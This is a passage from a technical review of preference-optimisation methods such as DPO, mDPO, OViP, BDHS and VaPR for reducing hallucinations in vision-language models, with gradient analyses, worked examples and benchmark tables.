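$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m')}\right)$$

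Both terms contain the same answer, so its length, style and plausibility cancel. A model that ignores images gives both terms the same value and cannot get the loss below 0.69. The full mDPO objective adds this loss to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor term that discourages the model from making the chosen answer less likely.

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, answer level |
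|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor term | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image loss | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image loss helped more than the anchor term, but more than half of mDPO's gain on MMHal-Bench appeared only when Wang and colleagues used both. One possible reason is that the image loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between two scores, so training can lower this loss while making the chosen answer less likely under both images. The anchor term discourages this.

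About half of the gain over DPO came from one type of question, in which the prompt makes a false claim about the image. The average score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17, as one would expect if the model used the image more. But Bunny's Cover on AMBER fell from 74.1% with DPO to 67.4% with mDPO, so it also avoided some hallucinations by mentioning fewer objects. The benefit was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose MMHal-Bench score was 2.14 with DPO and 2.39 with mDPO.

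The image loss rules out text shortcuts but still allows a visual one. A model could learn to recognise crops and lower the probability of every detailed answer whenever it sees one, without checking whether the answer fits the image. The choice of the worse image therefore matters. When Wang and colleagues used a random picture, the answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7%, compared with 27.0% for small crops. They suggest random pictures are too easy to tell apart from the right one.

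*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, which edits the objects in the image instead. A detector finds the objects mentioned in the text, and an image generator deletes some of them or replaces them with plausible alternatives. In the desk photograph, it might replace the notebook with a mouse. Most of the picture stays the same, so the model has to notice the edited object. In the paper's comparison, deleting or replacing objects reduced hallucinations more than cropping, adding noise or using a random picture.

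EMPO also uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, with the same image and answer, and gives more weight to words that name key objects. Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on answers from the RLAIF-V dataset. On Object HalBench, 19.1% of the model's answers contained a hallucination after ordinary DPO, compared with 7.2% after EMPO. The rate was 10.8% when they left out the image pairs, so about 70% of EMPO's improvement over DPO did not depend on them.

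A worse image can also come from the model's own mistakes. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples 16 answers from the model at each training step. A language model scores them against a reference answer, and the method pairs a good answer with a clearly worse one. The language model then describes a scene in which the worse answer would be right, and an image generator draws it. If the model being trained wrongly reported a mouse on the desk, the new image would show one. Training combines DPO on the two answers with an image loss on the original and generated images.

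OViP's image loss also includes the model's probability of the answer with no image. But with the paper's settings, these extra terms cancel exactly, leaving mDPO's image loss with a generated picture in place of the crop.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Iterative DPO collects new answers from the model during training but has no image loss. The last column is the sum of the accuracy changes, in percentage points, on four general benchmarks.

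| Training | Object HalBench, answer level | AMBER Cover | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 50.0% | 1.90 | 57.2 | – |
| DPO | 26.6% | 48.9% | 2.35 | 56.7 | −3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.1% | 48.7% | 2.32 | 56.4 | −3.0 |
| mDPO | 25.5% | 48.6% | 2.55 | 55.8 | −3.1 |
| OViP | 33.2% | 51.1% | 2.52 | 63.1 | +0.9 |

On this data, mDPO was only slightly better than DPO on most measures, so the large gain with Bunny does not extend to every model and dataset. OViP left more hallucinations in descriptions than DPO, but its answers were more complete and helpful, and it avoided the loss of general accuracy. Fresh answers alone do not seem to explain this, because iterative DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO. OPA-DPO also has an image term.

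### Answers written with a poor view of the image

Another approach keeps the ordinary DPO loss but has the model write the rejected answer without a clear view of the image. The model will then tend to guess the missing details from what usually appears in such a scene, and these guesses should resemble its real hallucinations.

The second stage of POVID creates the rejected answer by adding noise to the image. At each position in the chosen answer, the model sees the noisy image and the correct preceding words, and predicts the next token. These predictions form the rejected answer. Amirloo and colleagues found that the right amount of noise varies from image to image, and that with too much noise the model mostly comments on the pixels. They also found that predicting one token at a time can produce nonsense, for example by changing half of a two-word noun. The model would be unlikely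 to write such an answer, so it learns little from rejecting it.

Their alternative is bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), which has three steps:

1. **Attention masking.** BDHS hides a random 99% or so of the image vectors from the language model. They chose such a high share because the vectors in LLaVA-1.6 overlap a great deal.
2. **Reference-guided generation.** BDHS cuts each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point, and the model completes it with the masked image. Each new sentence starts from the correct text before it, so errors do not build up. If the part before the cut begins with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps that word half the time.
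3. **Similarity filter.** A separate model compares the meaning of the rejected and chosen answers. If they are too similar, BDHS tries again, and after five attempts it lets the model write the whole answer without guidance.

In the desk example, the model might receive "A laptop and a green lamp stand on a desk, with" and finish the sentence with "a mouse beside them". The two answers then differ in the part that required the image.

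Amirloo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.6-7B with 5,000 prompts and chosen answers from POVID, changing only the rejected answers. They used the same measures as in their comparison of datasets.

| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| Errors inserted by GPT-4V | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
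| GPT-4V's errors and POVID's noisy-image answers | 88.3 | 2.64 | 80.2 | 69.4 |
| BDHS with noisy images instead of masking | 88.6 | 2.48 | 84.5 | 75.2 |
| BDHS | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 75.6 |
| BDHS, with new answers during training | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 74.1 |

BDHS made the model more helpful and raised its recall without an outside model to write errors. It improved the MMHal-Bench score only when the model wrote new rejected answers during training. The pairs may still contain text cues, because the chosen answers come from an existing dataset while the model wrote the endings of the rejected ones.

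Shin tried a simpler version on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found no benefit. The chosen answers were reference answers, and the model wrote the rejected ones without the image. DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy on two of POPE's three versions and did not significantly change hallucination in captions. Giving extra weight to tokens to which the model gave high probability without the image made no measurable difference, though the average weight rose only from 1 to 1.03. Shin did not use the chosen answer to guide the rejected one, so the two could differ in many ways besides their use of the image. That may be why BDHS did better, but the models and data also differed.

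### Comparing a better view with a worse one

P²-DPO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also improves the view for the chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues observed that a model often attends to the right part of the image but still answers wrongly. Their method uses the model's attention to find the region most relevant to the question. For the chosen answer, the model receives the original image, an enlarged view of that region and a more detailed prompt. For the rejected answer, it receives the image with the region partly erased. ViPSy also helps the model with the chosen answer, but with a text hint.

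Another set of pairs uses noisy images. The model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image and the chosen one from the clean image, using a decoding method that favours words the clean image makes more likely. The model is then trained on both answers with the noisy image, so that it learns to give the better answer even when the image is poor.

No person or outside model judges the answers. The method assumes that a better view produces a better answer, and its filters check only that the text is fluent and the log-probability gap is suitable for training. A calibration loss, similar to mDPO's comparison of images, also rewards the model when the chosen answer is much more likely with the enhanced image than with the damaged one.

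Zhang and colleagues compared P²-DPO with ordinary DPO on the human corrections in RLHF-V, using the same prompts. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1.97 on MMHal-Bench before training, 2.08 with DPO and 2.43 with P²-DPO. Its HalRate on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 34.5% with DPO and to 26.7% with P²-DPO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, also improved, from 3.47 to 3.94 on MMHal-Bench and from 29.0% to 24.9% on AMBER. In a separate ablation of P²-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a HalRate of 29.3% with the full method and 33.1% without the calibration loss. The main table gives 26.7% for what appears to be the same full method, so small differences between versions may not be reliable.

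The paper also has a theoretical argument for contrasting views. It divides the model's parameters into those that mainly handle vision and those that mainly handle language. For the vision parameters, the DPO update is proportional to

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)$$

If an annotator changes only a few words, the gradients for the two answers are similar and largely cancel, so the update is small. If the chosen answer depends heavily on the image and the rejected one hardly does, the gradients should differ more and the update should be larger.

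Zhang and colleagues present this argument as partly heuristic. The conclusion about larger updates follows from two assumptions that the paper does not prove: that the vision gradient tends to be larger for answers that carry more information about the image, and that dividing the parameters into vision and language parameters is a reasonable approximation.

A larger update is also not necessarily more useful. In the pair that differs only in "notebook" and "mouse", the gradients for the earlier words cancel completely, because those words and everything before them are identical. Most of what remains concerns the words that should depend on the image. When the two answers are very different, much of the update may concern wording. Amirloo and colleagues therefore designed BDHS to keep the two answers close, so that training concentrates on the image.

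### Removing the cues from the text

*Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) shows that a text cue can badly mislead training. The task was to classify people as cognitively normal or in decline from clinical data and brain images. To stop a model from mentioning MRI scans without evidence, the researchers built 17,202 preference pairs whose rejected answers mentioned MRI, but they didn't check whether each mention was false. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these pairs with a variant of DPO, its score rose from 0.153 to 0.459 with text alone but fell from 0.723 to 0.477 with all the data, including images. The model may have learned to ignore evidence from the scans as well as to avoid mentioning them, although the experiment does not establish the cause.

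VaPR (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) is designed to remove such cues by making the rejected answer match the chosen one in length and style. GPT-4o creates the rejected answers by editing answers from LLaVA's SFT data, changing only the words relevant to the task. For example, if the chosen answer is that four planes are visible, the rejected answer is that six are. The dataset has 30,000 of these pairs, covering objects, colours, counting, positions and other tasks.

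Wadhawan and colleagues compared it with earlier datasets. The edit distance between two answers is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

| Dataset | Average edit distance (words) | Average difference in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 |

CSR, the last of these, is another method in which the model produces its own pairs. HA-DPO has a large edit distance even though GPT-4 rewrote both answers in the same style, so a shared style does not guarantee similar sentences.

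During training on POVID, the model soon gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in every pair. With VaPR, it improved more slowly and did not get every pair right. Wadhawan and colleagues take the quick success on POVID as a sign that the model was using length and style. The reward-model experiment of Amirloo and colleagues also pointed to a shortcut in POVID.

VaPR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench from 64.8 to 76.2, compared with 70.1 for POVID. On NaturalBench, the 7B model's score rose from 12.7 to 14.5 and the 13B model's from 14.9 to 18.2. NaturalBench is more informative because it combines paired questions with paired images, so a model gains little from general answering habits. The POPE score fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.4. Stronger models improved less, with an average gain over ten benchmarks of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL.

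Fine-tuning LLaVA on the chosen answers alone lowered its scores, so the improvement came from the contrast with the rejected ones. The two answers in a VaPR pair differ by only a few words, yet training on these pairs still improved results on visual tasks, which counts against a strong reading of the gradient argument in *P2-DPO*. VaPR does not remove every text cue, because the rejected answer is always the edited one and an edit can make a sentence less plausible. Repeating the no-image experiment on these pairs would test more directly whether the chosen answer can still be identified from the text alone.

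*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) keeps existing pairs and limits how much the model learns from easy ones. It estimates difficulty by using CLIP to measure how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA to measure how much more probable the chosen answer is. A pair counts as easy if either gap is large. DA-DPO multiplies each pair's margin by a factor between 1 and 2, which is higher for easier pairs. An easy pair therefore reaches a low loss after a smaller change in the model, and has less influence from then on.

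Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO lowered the HalRate on AMBER only from 36.4% to 35.7%, while DA-DPO lowered it to 28.0%. DA-DPO also avoided most of the damage to general abilities. Accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, was 62.0% before training, 45.3% with DPO and 59.8% with DA-DPO. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs did not consistently improve results, perhaps because it also removed useful examples.

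Qiu and colleagues divided their preference pairs into four groups by difficulty and found that the model generally learned more from the second-hardest group than from the hardest. They attribute this to mislabelled pairs in the hardest group, where the rejected answer was correct.

Both of DA-DPO's difficulty measures use the image, so a pair can count as easy even if answering correctly requires the image. CLIP might easily identify the lamp in the photograph as green rather than red. DA-DPO would then reduce the pair's influence, even though the model needs the image to get it right.

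## Why might a model fail to learn from answers it would not have written?

A model may learn little from a preference pair, even one that depends on the image, if it would hardly ever write the chosen answer itself. Yang and colleagues made this argument in January 2025, and later papers on vision-language models often cite it as the reason to use on-policy data. They argued that an answer that is rare under the reference model stays rare under DPO's optimal policy, and that the gradient shrinks before training has made such an answer likely.

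### Reweighting the reference model

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. For two answers to the same image and prompt, this means

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x,m)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,m)}+\frac{r(x,m,y_w)-r(x,m,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each have 100 tokens, their log-probabilities under the reference model are −200 and −60, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If a judge would prefer the chosen answer 95% of the time, the reward gap is about 3. Dividing that by $\beta$ raises the chosen answer's log-probability by about 30 relative to the rejected one's, so under the best policy the rejected answer's log-probability is still about 110 higher. To make the two equally likely, the reward gap would have to be 14, which in the Bradley-Terry model means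 a judge would pick the rejected answer less than once in a million comparisons.

Yang and colleagues make the same point using the KL divergence, which has no upper limit for answers that the reference model almost never writes. They therefore conclude that a policy trained towards this objective can "never" learn a strictly off-policy answer.

A model can in principle learn an answer it was very unlikely to write. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so the KL penalty for making such an answer more likely is finite, though it can be large. Raising an answer from a log-probability of −200 to a 10% chance adds about 20 to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 2 units of reward at $\beta=0.1$. Starting from −60, the penalty is about 0.6.

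A model may never write a token that it gives a low probability, even if that probability is above zero. Yang and colleagues collected their training answers by sampling from at most the 30 most probable tokens at each step, so a token ranked lower could not appear. In their benchmark tests, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

### How the gradient shrinks

The weight that the DPO gradient gives to each pair follows from the loss. Let $M$ be the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(M)$ with respect to $M$ is $-\sigma(-M)$, and the reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so

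$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, and the weight $\sigma(-M)$ falls from 0.5 towards zero as the margin grows. (In one passage, Yang and colleagues print the weight with the sign of the margin reversed, but their gradient formula is correct.)

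The table continues the example with 100-token answers and adds a second pair, whose chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −60. In both pairs, training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 30 and lowers the rejected answer's by 20.

| | Unlikely chosen answer | Likely chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, before → after | −200 → −170 | −60 → −30 |
| Rejected answer, before → after | −60 → −80 | −60 → −80 |
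| Margin after training | 0.1 × (30 + 20) = 5 | 5 |
| Gradient weight after training | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Typical token probability in the chosen answer, after training | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The weight has fallen to just over 1% of its starting value in both pairs. By then the likely answer has become very probable, but the unlikely one is still much less probable than the rejected answer.

The weight is the same because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gains as much implicit reward as one that rises from one in a thousand to certainty. Unlikely tokens also gain log-probability faster. In a choice between two tokens, a small gradient step on their scores raises the log-probability of a token with 1% probability about 98 times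 as much as that of a token with 90% probability. An off-policy answer can therefore gain a large margin quickly while the model remains unlikely to write it.

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so each answer has the same probability under both, their ratio is 1 and the implicit reward is 0. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight of 0.5, however unlikely its answers are, and the weight falls only as training increases the margin. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P²-DPO* that the gradient vanishes for unlikely answers, because the implicit reward of the chosen answer goes to infinity as its reference probability approaches zero. That would follow if the policy's own probability stayed fixed, but at the start of training it is as small as the reference probability.

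How soon the weight falls depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, training could raise the unlikely answer's log-probability from −200 to −60 and lower the rejected answer's to −80, and the margin would still be only 1.6. The weight would then be 0.17, a third of its starting value. The gradient also contains a factor of $\beta$, but a higher learning rate can offset that.

The argument is also much weaker for small corrections than for complete rewrites. In the desk example, suppose the two answers differ only in one word, and the model gives "mouse" a probability of 61% and "notebook" a probability of about one in 1,100. Raising "notebook" to 41% and lowering "mouse" to 22% produces a margin of only 0.7 from these words, with a gradient weight of 0.33. Training on the pair can therefore correct the mistake long before the gradient fades. Yang and colleagues apply their argument to corrected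 answers in general, but judging by this arithmetic, it seems to matter most when the model gives many words in an answer a low probability.

### Does DPO really stay close to the reference model?

The KL penalty appears in the derivation of DPO but not in its loss, which contains only the probabilities of answers in the dataset. The penalty can therefore fail to keep the policy close to the reference model.

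One such failure occurs when preferences are deterministic, meaning the same answer in a pair always wins. No finite reward gap fits such preferences exactly, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar and colleagues made this point when they proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO whose loss has a finite target for the gap. Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so their preferences look deterministic.

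This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, since it implies that DPO moves too far from the reference model, while they argue that it doesn't move far enough. The two claims differ partly because they concern different lengths of training. In the example above, raising the log-probability of the unlikely chosen answer to −60 and lowering that of the rejected one to −80 requires a margin of 16. If each unit of gradient always changed the log-probabilities by the same amount, going from a margin of 5 to 16 would take almost 60,000 times as long as going from 0 to 5. Unlimited training would make the chosen answer likely, but real training stops much earlier.

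*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that does not require deterministic preferences. Its example has three possible answers, of which the reference model writes only two. Suppose those two are equally good, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A policy whose implicit reward is wrong by 0.01 on both answers can give each a probability of 45.2%, leaving 9.5% for the third. The DPO loss does not change, because the error is the same for both answers and the margin between them is still zero. But the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the reference model gives the third answer zero probability.

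Xu and colleagues constructed an example in which DPO picks an answer that RLHF would give zero probability. This contradicts the claim that DPO can only produce what the reference model already produces. It does not show that DPO will learn the right new answers, because the probability can go to an answer that no one has judged.

Song and colleagues analyse this problem in terms of coverage, or how well the data represent the answers that a trained policy might give. Their condition for DPO is global coverage, which requires a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$ and every answer,

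$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

They prove that DPO can fail badly without this condition. When the condition holds, the gap between DPO and the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on answers from the reference model.

Softmax models technically satisfy this condition, because they give no answer zero probability. But if a possible answer has a log-probability of −200, $C$ must be at least $e^{200}$, which makes the guarantee useless. RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because it samples from the current policy and penalises its divergence directly. This assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to give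 DPO enough coverage for the most advanced models, even ignoring the dataset's limited size.

Song and colleagues developed HyPO to restore the missing restraint. It adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which do not need to be judged. On a text-only summarisation task, using HyPO instead of DPO reduced the KL divergence of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised its win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the divergence with DPO was at least 0.85 per token, which shows that ordinary DPO can move a model far from its starting point.

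New answers sampled from the model may also help as training data. According to Song and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues concluded from their experiments that combining such answers with a contrastive loss, such as DPO's, works best. This is compatible with the coverage theorems, but they concern the KL penalty and which answers the data covers, and do not prove that every on-policy pair is better than an off-policy one.

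### What happens to the model's favourite wrong word?

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* that off-policy training leaves a model's dominant hallucinations in place. They consider a case where the model's most probable next word is hallucinated and the off-policy answer used for training has a correct word in that position. In this case, they argue, the hallucinated word will remain more probable than every correct word except the one in that answer.

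Their proof, in the appendix, depends on several simplifications:

- Training raises the probability of one target token, as in SFT, and there is no rejected answer.
- The features that the network computes from the image and text stay fixed, and training changes only the last layer, which turns those features into token scores.
- The steps are small enough to approximate continuous training.

Under these assumptions, one step changes the score $s_k$ of each token $k$ to

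$$s_k-\eta\,(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=\text{target}])$$

where $p_k$ is its current probability, the last term is 1 for the target and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ combines the learning rate with the size of the features. The target's score rises. The other scores fall in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable wrong word loses the most.

In the desk example, suppose the target is "notebook" and "notepad" would also be correct. With $\eta=1$, training changes the probabilities as follows:

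| Next word | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse (wrong) | 60% | 41% | 25% |
| notepad (correct) | 30% | 28% | 19% |
| notebook (target) | 10% | 31% | 56% |

"Mouse" stays ahead of "notepad", as the result predicts, but its lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6. The paper states that the lead cannot shrink, although its own update formula implies that it can. A large enough step could even reverse the order. More importantly, the target overtakes "mouse", so the model now gives a correct answer.

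The result also leaves out the part of DPO that lowers the rejected answer's probability. If the chosen answer has "notebook" where the rejected one has "mouse", and the text before them is the same, DPO raises the score of "notebook" and lowers the score of "mouse" by the same amount. One step of size 1 from the same starting point gives "mouse" 28%, "notepad" 38% and "notebook" 34%, so both correct words are now more likely than "mouse".

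The proof therefore has little bearing on DPO on corrected answers, where the rejected word is the model's own mistake. It is more relevant to pairs with inserted errors, because rejecting a red lamp does not directly lower the probability of "mouse". Even there, the same equations would apply if the model had sampled "notebook" itself, so the proof does not depend on who wrote the target word.

### Why chosen answers can become less likely

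In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, and lowers the rejected one more, unlike in the examples so far, where the chosen answer was assumed to become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even though the training loss has gone down.

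The experiments tested text-only models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, each model was trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. This was repeated with ten prompts for each pair of answers. The table shows three examples, with the largest fall during training averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token | Examples of tokens that gained |
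|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The Llama example is harmless because the meaning stays the same. In the other two examples, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

A toy example shows how this can happen. Language models compute a token's score by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector for that token. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is −1 − (−2) = 1. Moving it by 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the margin between them grows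 as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

The problem tends to be worse when the two answers are similar from the model's point of view. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

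A higher CHES score means that the chosen and rejected answers are more similar and that the chosen one is more likely to lose probability. In a test with longer answers, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

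The analysis covers both on-policy and off-policy pairs, so using the model's own answers does not remove the risk. Pairs that differ by only a few words help isolate visual details, but the analysis raises a concern about them too. Similar wording alone is not a reliable warning sign, however. Razin and colleagues found that the CHES score identified the pairs responsible for displacement, while measures based on shared tokens did not.

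### How unlikely rejected answers cause trouble

The rejected answer can also harm training if it is too far from what the model would write. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves probability towards the model's most likely answer. In the simplified setting used above, lowering a token's probability raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

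The table uses new invented probabilities for the desk photograph. It shows the effect of one step of size 1 that only lowers the rejected word.

| Next word | Before | After rejecting "penguin" | After rejecting "mouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse (wrong) | 60% | 68% | 44% |
| notebook (correct) | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| cup (wrong) | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| penguin (wrong) | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Rejecting the penguin makes the real hallucination more likely and the correct word less likely. Rejecting the mouse, which is the model's own mistake, has the desired effect. This is a separate reason to use on-policy data because it concerns rejected answers, while Yang and colleagues focused mainly on chosen ones. The thesis suggests that on-policy DPO often works better partly because the model is more likely to produce the rejected answers. For off-policy data, it proposes training the model on both the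 chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are more probable when DPO starts to lower their probability.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to vision-language models in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. They argue that the gradient weight falls too slowly when the rejected answer is already unlikely. They are most concerned about pairs with $\sigma(M)$ between 0.8 and 0.99 (margins of about 1.4 to 4.6), where DPO has already separated the answers fairly well but continues to lower the probability of the rejected one.

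Yang and colleagues would like the update on an unlikely chosen answer to last longer, while Zhang, Cai and colleagues would like the update on an unlikely rejected answer to end sooner. Standard DPO cannot do both, because a single weight controls the two updates. The method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, CW-DPO, multiplies only the rejected answer's part of the margin by

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l)-\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

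where $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ marks the level below which an answer counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how gradual the change is. With a floor of −3 and $\tau=1$, for example, an answer with an average of −1 has a weight of 0.88, and one with an average of −5 has a weight of 0.12.

CW-DPO also has a modified SFT stage and mostly uses rejected answers from the model itself. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from 70.2 to 74.6, compared with 71.1 for DPO. It also improved scores on three captioning benchmarks. However, these tests are not designed to measure hallucination, and the comparison with DPO does not separate the effects of CW-DPO's several changes.

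*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, when updates lower the probability of rejected answers. It uses an existing training method that penalises steep curvature, which changes the optimiser but not the preference pairs.

Removing the rejected answers might also be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the two answers during DPO on text-only models. Early in training, the chosen answers account for most of the progress and the rejected ones hinder it. Later, the rejected answers help shape behaviour on data unlike the training set, which may be one reason that DPO generalises better than SFT.

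### Keeping the chosen answer likely

Wang and colleagues address the falling probability of chosen answers directly, with the anchor term in mDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\delta\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a target for the chosen answer's implicit reward, and is zero by default. In the motorcycle example, DPO gave the same loss whether that reward was 0.2 or −0.2. The anchor term gives a loss of 0.60 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, so it favours making the chosen answer more likely.

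The term only adds a penalty that grows as the reward falls, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing the reward above $\delta$. It also does not solve the problem of unlikely chosen answers. Once the log-probability of the 100-token answer has risen from −200 to −170, its implicit reward is 3 and the anchor term's gradient weight has fallen to 0.05.

Yang and colleagues use the same term in OPA-DPO, their method for training a model on corrected answers. When they removed the term, the share of AMBER descriptions in which the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.6% to 6.7%. The hallucination rate (HalRate) rose only from 11.6% to 13.2%, so the term's main benefit seems to have been fluency.

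Song and colleagues show that a fall in the chosen answer's probability can be useful when neither answer in a pair is the best one. In the desk pair, the rejected answer mentions both a mouse and a cup of coffee, and the chosen one mentions only the mouse. Ideally, the model would learn to avoid invented objects in general and give an answer that mentions neither. The chosen answer would then become less likely because a better one had replaced it.

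One example represents three answers as points on a line, with the chosen answer halfway between the rejected one and a better one that is not in the data. If all three start at 33%, one DPO step can lower the chosen answer to 31% and the rejected one to 19%, while raising the better one to 51%. This is the same mechanism that turned "No" into "Yes", but here it leads to a better answer. An anchor therefore makes most sense when the chosen answer is known to be good. If the chosen answer still contains an error, the anchor may help to preserve it.

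### What happened to the revised answers

Yang and colleagues also measured whether DPO made off-policy answers more likely, using the average log-probability per token of each of 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. The distribution of these averages barely changed after DPO without their extra SFT stage, but shifted clearly upward after the full OPA-DPO method.

They then measured how much each model had changed by calculating the KL divergence between two models' next-token predictions at every position in the revised answers and averaging the results.

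| Comparison | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO and the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| SFT stage alone and the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| Full method and the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| Full method and the model after its SFT stage | 0.025 | 0.036 |

If a model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.039 corresponds to the probability of one token rising from 50% to about 64%, and a divergence of 0.371 corresponds to it rising to about 90%.

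These figures support the claim that plain DPO hardly taught the model to write the revised answers, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. Most of the movement came from SFT, and DPO moved the model slightly less after the answers had become on-policy than before. If unfamiliar answers had been the main obstacle for DPO, one might have expected it to move the model more once they were familiar.

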